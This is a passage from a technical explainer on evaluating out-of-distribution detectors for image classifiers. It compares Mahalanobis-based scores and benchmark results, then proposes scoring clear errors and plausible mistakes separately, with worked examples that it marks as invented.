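In the 100 shared directions of the example, the class means are all equal, so B is zero. The terms for those directions are identical in D_c and D_0, so they cancel. In the last direction, B is large if there are many classes, so subtracting D_0 removes little. The near-OOD input now stands out, but the far-OOD input gets the same score as an ordinary ID input because all of its deviations cancel.

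The example suggests that the subtraction should help on near inputs and may hurt on far ones, though real features don't divide so neatly. We can check this against Shin and Kim's results below, where each cell gives the near AUROC followed by the far AUROC. ViT-B/16 and Swin-T are vision transformers, and "normalised" means that the method first scales every feature vector to length 1.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
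|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0% / 85.2% | 73.5% / 86.0% | 76.8% / 86.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4% / 74.1% | 79.0% / 92.7% | 75.2% / 91.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 76.7% / 86.2% | 80.0% / 92.6% | 78.2% / 92.3% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 74.7% / 95.1% | 79.9% / 93.3% | 78.9% / 93.7% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 75.8% / 85.2% | 80.1% / 92.6% | 79.7% / 92.4% |

Subtracting the background distance improved near AUROC in all six comparisons but improved far AUROC in only two. Far AUROC fell most on ResNet-50 with normalised features, by almost 10 points. On Textures alone, it fell from 98.3% to 81.2%. This fits the explanation if texture pictures differ from ImageNet photographs mostly in directions that don't separate the classes.

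With ResNet-50, the normalised Mahalanobis score ranks second of the 18 detectors on far datasets but twelfth on near ones, behind maximum softmax probability.

However, the pattern of doing well on far inputs and poorly on near ones is only a tendency. Without normalisation, Mahalanobis distance is worse than maximum softmax probability on both near and far inputs with ResNet-50, but better on both with ViT-B/16. Normalisation raised its near and far averages on ResNet-50 by about 20 points each, so much of the original failure came from variation in the length of the feature vectors. The subtraction may partly correct for this variation, which would explain why it also improved far AUROC on the unnormalised features.

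### Adding a signal for near inputs

Shin and Kim keep the existing score and add a second one aimed at near inputs. For each class, they find 16 directions in which its training features are especially active. They measure how unusual an input is within the 16 directions of its predicted class, using that class's covariance. They put both scores on the same scale and add half of the new one to the original.

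This raised near AUROC for all 18 detectors on each of seven networks. The choice of directions mattered, because 16 random directions did not improve the normalised Mahalanobis score on any of the three networks in the table above.

The new measure is weaker on Textures, where it lowered the AUROC of nine of the 18 detectors on ViT-B/16 and nine on Swin-T. Shin and Kim suggest that close-up pictures of textures, which lack objects and scenes, deviate little in the directions that characterise a class. Beyond a certain point, giving the new measure more weight also tended to reduce far AUROC, often while near AUROC was still improving.

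An overall average can make a useful change look harmful. On ViT-B/16, adding the measure to the normalised Mahalanobis score raised near AUROC from 79.9% to 81.1% and lowered far AUROC from 93.3% to 92.3%. The overall average fell by 0.1 points because it includes more far datasets than near ones. If the two groups had equal weight, it would have risen by 0.1 points.

### Earlier evidence from scenes and text

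The choice of test set also changed detector rankings in earlier work. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) used a network trained on Places365 to classify scenes. They argue that a picture's source shouldn't decide whether it is OOD. For example, an ImageNet photograph labelled "bed" may show a bedroom, so the scene classifier's answer "bedroom" would be acceptable.

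They compared six detectors on several OOD sets. Five rely on the classifier's outputs. The sixth, OODL, ignores those outputs and trains a separate classifier on features from one layer to recognise ID images. The table shows AUROCs for three of the six:

| OOD test | Maximum softmax probability | Largest logit | OODL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 94.8% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet without the 32 shared classes | 64.4% | 69.8% | 71.3% |
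| ImageNet, similar classes found automatically | 62.3% | 66.3% | 69.5% |
| ImageNet and SUN397, sorted by hand | 69.6% | 75.9% | 67.5% |

The third test used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to find ImageNet classes similar to the Places365 scenes and counted 140 of them as ID. For the fourth, people sorted the classes by hand, and the researchers added pictures from SUN397, another scene collection. OODL was the best of the six detectors on house numbers and the worst on the hand-sorted set.

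OODL kept its lead when the sorting was automatic, so it doesn't always fail on near inputs. Recalcati and colleagues suggest that OODL's boundary between ID and OOD may be too simple for the harder task. They also warn that the people sorting the classes may have favoured the network's own biases, which would reward detectors based on the network's outputs. The hand-sorted test changed both the labels and the sources of the pictures, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The study also used only one ID dataset and one network.

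The researchers also looked at how the classifier labelled OOD images. It made a mistake few people would make, labelling towers, lighthouses and telescopes as bank vaults, apparently because of their round shapes.

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, compared detectors on 14 pairs of English text datasets. They separated background shift, such as a change in style or domain, from semantic shift, where the classes change. Density methods, which use the likelihood a language model assigns to the text, did better under background shift, while methods based on a classifier's confidence did better under semantic shift.

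This makes sense because every word contributes to a text's likelihood, including the many words that reflect style and have little to do with the class. A change of style affects much of the text, while a new class may affect only a few words. An average over all 14 pairs would therefore depend on how many pairs of each kind the benchmark included.

### The highest scores and what the networks had seen

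For the three main networks, the highest near AUROC that Shin and Kim report is 81.6%, from Swin-T with GEN plus the new near-OOD measure. GEN scores an input by how spread out its softmax probabilities are. The highest far AUROC is 95.7%, from ResNet-50 with ASH, which removes many of the values in a late layer and adjusts the rest. Both networks were trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

These are not records for the benchmark, because Zhang and colleagues had already reported 82.2% near and 96.1% far for ASH on a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, a method that alters and mixes copies of the training images. Shin and Kim used standard versions of the networks, so they didn't test this combination.

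A detector's score also depends heavily on the network it is used with. ASH had the best near and far averages of the 18 original detectors on the standard ResNet-50, but on ViT-B/16 its near and far AUROCs were 53.2% and 51.6%, close to chance. Zhang and colleagues found no detector that won on every benchmark and suggest that many methods suit convolutional networks better than transformers.

Pretraining data matters just as much. SSB-hard's 980 classes come from ImageNet-21k, the larger collection on which Fort and colleagues pretrained their transformer. A network pretrained on it has probably learned to recognise many of the supposedly unseen classes from labelled examples, even if its final training used only the 1,000 ID classes. The networks in Shin and Kim's comparison lack this advantage because their training labels covered only the ID classes.

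Unlike the memos in Balachandran's first test, these classes need not be in the detector's ID data. Pretraining should make them easier to detect, because the network has already learned features that set them apart. This can help in use if unfamiliar inputs also come from classes in the pretraining data. But a high AUROC on SSB-hard would then be weak evidence that the detector can recognize inputs from classes new to the network. The problem is harder to check for models such as CLIP, whose training data has no fixed list of classes.

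### What the tables leave out

None of these tables shows which near-OOD errors were plausible mistakes. An AUROC on NINCO combines its 64 classes, so it can't show whether a detector performed poorly on the confusing fur seals or on the easier donuts.

The near averages also don't show how much room for improvement remains. Because SSB-hard contains ID objects, even a perfect detector might have an AUROC of only about 79% on it. One of Shin and Kim's combinations reached 78.5%, so some of its apparent errors on SSB-hard are probably correct answers.

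On NINCO, the combination with the highest near average had an AUROC of 87.0%. Under the overlap model, 26% of the images would have to be fully confusable with ID images to explain that score. Such a large share seems unlikely, since NINCO leaves out doubtful images. The detector probably makes many avoidable errors on NINCO, but people would have to judge the individual images to confirm that any of them are clear errors.

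## How to score clear errors and plausible mistakes separately

Harang and Rudd called in 2018 for evaluations that separate clear errors from plausible mistakes, but the standard measures still pool them. Several published protocols partly address this. Some test detectors on inputs that nobody could confuse with the training data, and others consider the classifier's answer as well as the detector's decision.

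### Unit tests for obvious errors

Bitterwolf and colleagues provide 17 "OOD unit-tests" alongside NINCO's 64 classes of photographs. Each test consists of 400 simple synthetic images, such as plain black, white or grey pictures. A broken or covered camera could produce inputs like these, so a good detector should reject nearly all of them. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest failing a detector on a test if its FPR95 exceeds 10%.

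"In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation" recommends reporting the number of failed tests next to the average FPR on NINCO, not including the tests in that average, because the average could hide a serious weakness. For example, a detector that accepted every black image but rejected all other out-of-distribution inputs would have an average FPR of only 1.2% over the 64 classes and 17 tests.

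Many detectors that do well on photographs fail these tests. Mahalanobis distance, relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which combines a network's features with its logits, each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. With a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white and grey image, while maximum softmax probability accepted none.

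Unit tests cover only a few kinds of clear error. With a pretrained vision transformer, the Mahalanobis score accepted no images in seven of the tests, but it accepted 73% of NINCO's chicken quesadillas, often classified as burritos, and 69% of its spaghetti bolognese, often classified as carbonara.

A unit test would not include a letter O that is read as 0. In a set of letters built like NINCO, accepting that O as a digit would count as an error, but cleaning the set would probably remove a perfectly round O as doubtful.

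### Scoring against human expectation

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, argue that a detector should keep an input if the classifier's prediction matches what people expect, and reject it otherwise. If the classifier reads a 7 as a 1, accepting that 7 is an error. If it reads the 7 correctly, rejecting it is an error. Their measure is the detection error rate,

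DER = (FN + FP) / n,

where FN is the number of correctly classified inputs that the detector rejects, FP is the number of wrongly classified inputs that it accepts, and n is the number of test inputs.

Whether misclassified images count as ID can change which detector performs better. Zhu and colleagues compared maximum softmax probability with GradNorm, a score computed from a network's gradients, on a ResNet-50 and four OOD datasets. The FPR95 of maximum softmax probability was 27.5% worse than GradNorm's when all ImageNet validation images counted as ID, but 16.6% better when only the correctly classified images did. This is probably because classifiers tend to be less confident about images they get wrong. These images lower the 95% threshold, as the badly written 7 did in the first section's list of ten scores.

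In practice, Zhu and colleagues use the dataset's label in place of human expectation. An image from a new class has a label that the classifier can't output, so every prediction on it counts as wrong. If the classifier accepts a letter O and labels it 0, that counts as an error even if everyone who saw the image would also say 0. For a test set that contains only letters, FN is zero and DER equals the false positive rate.

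Using people's actual answers instead would create the opposite problem, because a mistake that most people make would go unpenalized. If most people read a round O as 0 and the classifier does too, DER would count accepting the O as correct and rejecting it as an error. To separate the two kinds of error, an evaluator needs to know both the true class of each input and how people read it.

### Scoring the classifier and detector together

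Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, introduced the open-set classification rate (OSCR). It is a curve that plots two rates against each other as the threshold τ moves:

CCR(τ) = share of ID inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a score of at least τ

FPR(τ) = share of OOD inputs that score at least τ.

*Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022) points out that AUROC doesn't show how well the classifier handles the known classes. The correct classification rate (CCR) does show this. *GHOST* (2025) uses OSCR as its main measure and also reports the FPR at the point where CCR is 95% of the classifier's accuracy without a detector.

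Suppose the classifier in the ten-score example reads its badly written 7 as a 1. Its accuracy is then 80%, so the measure in *GHOST* requires a CCR of at least 76%, which means the detector must accept the four digits classified correctly. It no longer has to accept the 7, so the threshold can rise from 0.62 to 0.90. The detector still accepts the O and the l but now rejects the S, which lowers FPR from 60% to 40%.

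An OSCR curve also shows how a network performs at strict thresholds. Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST digits and tested it on characters from the Devanagari script. At a threshold that let through 10% of those characters, the network classified 90.1% of digits correctly. At a threshold that let through 1%, it classified only 7.8% correctly. They trained another network to assign equal probability to all ten digits when given a handwritten letter. That network classified 97.9% of digits correctly when 10% of the Devanagari characters got through, and 95.8% when 1% did.

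Training on letters can lower CCR when some of them match digits. Suppose a round shape is a zero half of the time and an O half of the time. For the zeros, the training target is a probability of 100% for the digit 0. For the O's, it is 10% for every digit. The output that minimises the average loss gives the digit 0 a probability of 55%. A threshold above 55% rejects the O's, but it also rejects the matching zeros, which lowers CCR.

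In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) score the classifier and detector together with a single number. They count every wrong prediction and, by definition, every OOD input as a failure. Coverage is the share of all inputs that the detector accepts, and risk is the share of accepted inputs that are failures. Their measure, the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), averages risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

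In the ten-score example, a threshold of 0.62 accepts eight inputs. Four of them are failures (the O, the l, the S and the misread 7), so the risk is 50% at 80% coverage. For tests that focus on new classes, Jaeger and colleagues remove the misclassified ID inputs. Removing the misread 7 leaves three failures among seven accepted inputs, a risk of 43%.

They use a joint score because some detectors change the classifier itself. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet, which learns to estimate the probability of the correct class, separated a classifier's errors from its correct answers better than a dropout-based score did. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and the dropout-based score had the better AURC. Across all their tests, no published method consistently beat simple softmax scores. Specialised OOD scores did best mainly on far-OOD datasets.

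AURC also depends on how many OOD inputs are in the test. If s is the share of ID inputs, and a detector ranks all of them above every OOD input, then with no misclassified ID inputs

AURC = 1 − s + s ln s.

This ideal value is 0.153 for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images against 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, and 0.367 for the same CIFAR-10 images against SVHN's 26,032 test images. Jaeger and colleagues report 0.185 and 0.410 for a Mahalanobis detector on these pairs. If they used the full test sets, the SVHN result looks worse mostly because SVHN's test set is larger.

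OSCR and AURC don't separate plausible mistakes from clear errors either. An accepted O that the model reads as 0 is a false positive in OSCR and a failure in AURC. If the O and the K swapped scores in the ten-score example, none of these figures would change.

### A procedure with separate rates

The following procedure combines parts of these protocols with human labels for the OOD inputs. It is a synthesis and not an established standard.

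1. Clean the test set by checking every OOD item for ID content, and check that none of the OOD classes appeared in training.
2. Before running any detector, have several people label every remaining OOD item, or a random sample of them.
3. Set each detector's threshold on held-out ID data alone.
4. Report the false positive rate on clear items, the false positive rate on plausible items and the share of ID inputs rejected, each with a confidence interval.

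People need to do the first step because automated tools can miss wrong labels. These tools look for labels that disagree with the predictions of a model trained on the same labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 labelled documents, found that this approach fails when errors are frequent and systematic, because the model learns the errors too.

For the second step, the labellers could see one character at a time and choose one of the ten digits or "not a digit". They should know that letters may appear. Mixing in an equal number of real digits keeps them from assuming that every character is a letter. An item is plausible if at least half of the labellers choose a digit, and clear otherwise.

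Keeping the digit that each person chose lets an evaluator report how often the classifier's label on accepted plausible items matches the most common human answer. If the detector accepts a round O, it has accepted a plausible item, but if the classifier then labels it 4, the system has given an answer that people would not give.

For ImageNet, labellers could work from a list of likely classes, as NINCO's creators did, but the list should come from a network that isn't part of the comparison. Otherwise it could lead labellers towards the mistakes being studied.

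The third step uses only ID data because the outliers available to a researcher may differ from those the system receives in use, as Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) warn in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*. Zhu and colleagues also use only ID data, but they take it from correctly classified training images. A network often gives its training images higher scores than new ones, so a threshold set on training images may reject more than 5% of new ID inputs, a problem that held-out images avoid.

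Rounding can also distort the threshold. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) notes that many softmax probabilities can round to 1, and then no threshold achieves a low FPR. Jaeger and colleagues found that the usual 32-bit precision is not enough for some networks. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC for detecting misclassified images from 85.9% to 94.9%.

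### Two detectors with nearly the same pooled rate

Suppose that two digit detectors each reject 5% of digits. Detector A accepts 4% of clear letters and 60% of plausible ones. Detector B accepts 0.5% of clear letters and 90% of plausible ones. If 10% of the letters are plausible, the pooled false positive rates are

A: 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 60% = 9.6%

B: 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 90% = 9.45%.

B is slightly ahead. If 20% of the letters are plausible, A's pooled rate is 15.2% and B's is 18.4%, so A is well ahead even though neither detector has changed. The lead passes from B to A when the plausible share reaches 10.4%. That share depends on how someone built the test set, much as the weights in a benchmark's average depend on the number of near and far datasets.

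A test with 2,600 letters, 260 of them plausible, might give these counts, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear letters accepted | 94 of 2,340, or 4.0% (3.3–4.9%) | 12 of 2,340, or 0.5% (0.3–0.9%) |
| Plausible letters accepted | 156 of 260, or 60% (54–66%) | 234 of 260, or 90% (86–93%) |

In total, A accepts 250 letters and B accepts 246. A gap of four letters could easily be chance, so the pooled rates show no real difference between the detectors, even though the separate rates show two large differences.

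These intervals use Wilson's formula for proportions, which treats the letters as independent. But one person may have written many similar letters, which makes the intervals too narrow. A bootstrap can correct for this. The evaluator repeatedly draws writers at random, with replacement, recalculates the rates from their letters and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. To compare two detectors, the evaluator should use the same letters for both in each draw and take the difference between their rates as the result.

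A accepts only 60% of the plausible letters, which also needs an explanation. If those letters match digits, A should also reject about 40% of the matching digits. The human labels make this easy to check, because the labellers also saw real digits. If A rejects 40% of round O's but only 5% of round zeros, it relies on a difference that people don't notice, which might be a real difference in handwriting or a peculiarity of the dataset.

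### Weighing the errors by cost

Neither detector is better at everything, so the choice between them depends on how much each error matters. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) sets out the standard approach, which adds the expected cost of wrong answers to a fixed cost for each rejected input. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) extends this approach to OOD inputs, with different costs for rejecting ID and OOD inputs. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) has a similar setting that lets users weigh rejecting difficult ID inputs against rejecting OOD inputs.

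Giving clear errors and plausible mistakes their own costs leads to the following expected cost per input:

R = (1 − π) c_r r + π [(1 − q) c_c f_c + q c_p f_p].

Here π is the share of inputs in deployment that are OOD, and q is the share of those that are plausible. The detector rejects a share r of ID inputs and accepts a share f_c of clear OOD inputs and f_p of plausible ones. The penalties are c_r for a rejected ID input, c_c for a clear error and c_p for a plausible mistake. For simplicity, the formula gives no penalty for rejecting an OOD input and leaves out the classifier's mistakes on accepted ID inputs.

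A and B reject the same share of digits, so they tie when A's extra clear errors cost as much as B's extra plausible mistakes:

(1 − q) c_c (0.04 − 0.005) = q c_p (0.90 − 0.60),

which gives

c_c / c_p = 8.57 × q / (1 − q).

With 10% plausible items, they tie at a ratio of 0.95, so B is better if a clear error is at least as bad as a plausible mistake. With 20% plausible items, the ratio is 2.14, so B is better only if a clear error is more than about twice as bad. q should describe the inputs the system will receive in use, which may differ from the mix in the test set.

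The ID rejection rate can matter more than either kind of false positive, because ID inputs are usually far more common. Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 5,000 are OOD and 500 of those are plausible. A clear error adds 10 penalty points, a plausible mistake 5 and a rejected ID input 1. A's false positives add 3,300 points and B's add 2,475, so B is ahead by 825. But if B rejects 6% of ID inputs on the test data instead of 5%, it rejects 950 more of the system's 95,000 ID inputs at that rate, and A comes out ahead by 125.

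A threshold set to accept 95% of ID inputs won't accept exactly 95% of new ones, so every report should include the measured rejection rate. Results at a second threshold would also help, because the best threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is. Zhu and colleagues report results for 95% and 99%.

### When the labellers disagree

People will disagree about many items, and any cut-off between clear errors and plausible mistakes is partly arbitrary. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares the similar problem of deciding when an image counts as OOD to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains make a heap. The paper groups test images by how far their content and style have shifted from the ID data, instead of labelling each one ID or OOD. Most of the detectors it tested did much better as the shift in content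 grew.

Human votes can provide a similar scale. In the example with 2,600 letters, suppose that five people label each one and that three votes for a digit make it plausible. The evaluator can then repeat the calculation with other cut-offs. These invented results fit the counts above:

| Votes needed to count as plausible | Clear items accepted, A | Clear items accepted, B | Plausible items accepted, A | Plausible items accepted, B |
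|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.9% | 0.1% | 52% | 68% |
| 3 of 5 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 60% | 90% |
| 4 of 5 | 5.5% | 3.1% | 64% | 94% |

B makes fewer clear errors and A makes fewer plausible mistakes at every cut-off, so this result doesn't depend on the choice of three votes. The size of B's advantage does depend on it, since B's error rate on clear items varies from 0.1% to 3.1%. A report that says B makes an eighth as many clear errors as A should give the cut-off. If the order of A and B changed between cut-offs, the evaluation would not support a ranking.

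Low rates on clear items are also very sensitive to labelling mistakes. If 1% of the items labelled clear are really plausible, B's measured rate rises from 0.5% to 1.4%, while A's rises only from 4.0% to 4.6%. Five votes can easily give an item the wrong label. An item that 30% of people would read as a digit has a 16% chance of getting at least three of five votes for a digit. Collecting more votes on items where the first five people disagreed would reduce this problem. CIFAR-10H, a relabelling of the CIFAR-10 test set, has about 50 votes per image.

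### Why labelling only the errors is misleading

Showing people only the items that a detector accepted saves work, but it measures only the share of false positives that are plausible, not how many plausible items the detector rejected. In the example, 62% of A's false positives and 95% of B's are plausible. These figures make B's errors look more forgivable, but they leave out that B accepts 90% of plausible items and A only 60%.

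Detectors would also be harder to compare, because each would have its own set of labelled items. Jaeger and colleagues criticise research on classifier errors for a similar reason. A method that changes the classifier also changes which errors it has to find, so it can score well by adding errors that are easy to detect.

Images that models get wrong are more likely to have faulty labels. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined the 1,892 ImageNet validation images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Of those with a definite verdict from human relabelling, 61% were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of all the validation images. These figures imply that a mislabelled image was roughly 12 times as likely as a correctly labelled one to be misclassified by all 66. Guo studied classifiers, but faulty labels should also be more common among an OOD detector's false positives. An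 evaluator who checks only the accepted items will find labelling faults that count against detectors but miss those that favour them, such as ID images mislabelled as OOD that a detector wrongly rejected.

If the budget doesn't allow a large random sample, an evaluator can label all the accepted items and a random tenth of the rejected ones. Each labelled rejected item then counts ten times in both rates. With several detectors, the evaluator should group items by which detectors accepted them. The labellers must not know which group an item came from, since they may be more inclined to see a digit if they know that a detector accepted the item.

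*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) describes a plan of this kind for persistent classifier errors. Two reviewers will judge 200 of the 27,537 errors, drawn from 18 groups, without knowing which model made them, and the analysis will correct for unequal chances of selection. The paper reports no ratings yet.

### Plausible mistakes that do harm

Separate rates could make harmful mistakes easier to overlook. A developer could advertise B's 0.5% and leave out the 90%, even though plausible mistakes, such as mistaking mpox for chickenpox, can be dangerous. Evaluations should always report both rates together, along with the share of items labelled plausible. Without that share, a developer could improve the clear-error rate by labelling more items plausible.

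The seriousness of a mistake can also vary within each group, as it does for rare skin conditions. A medical test should therefore give mistakes on each condition their own weight and report each condition's false positive rate separately. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing the results for every OOD class, so readers can look up those for the inputs that matter most to them.

### How many items to label

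Labelling costs money, but a random sample is often enough. Take the 20,800 letters of the EMNIST test set, and suppose that 10% of them are plausible. To estimate a rate of about 50% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, one needs

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

plausible letters, which means a random sample of about 3,850 letters. The sample would also include some 3,465 clear letters, enough to estimate a false positive rate of 0.5% to within about 0.2 points.

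With an equal number of digits mixed in, five people would each judge 7,700 characters. At four seconds per character, that is about 8.6 hours per person, or 43 hours in total. A rougher comparison would take each person less than three hours. Estimating the 30-point gap between A and B on plausible letters to within 10 points requires about 127 plausible letters, or a sample of 1,270 letters.

Random sampling becomes impractical when plausible items are rare. If only 1% of the letters were plausible, the whole EMNIST test set would contain 208 of them. The evaluator could label a larger share of the classes most likely to contain look-alikes, such as O, I, L and S, and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. This avoids the bias of labelling only the errors, because the choice of what to label depends on the letter and not on a detector's output. The same labels can be reused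 for any detector tested on those letters.
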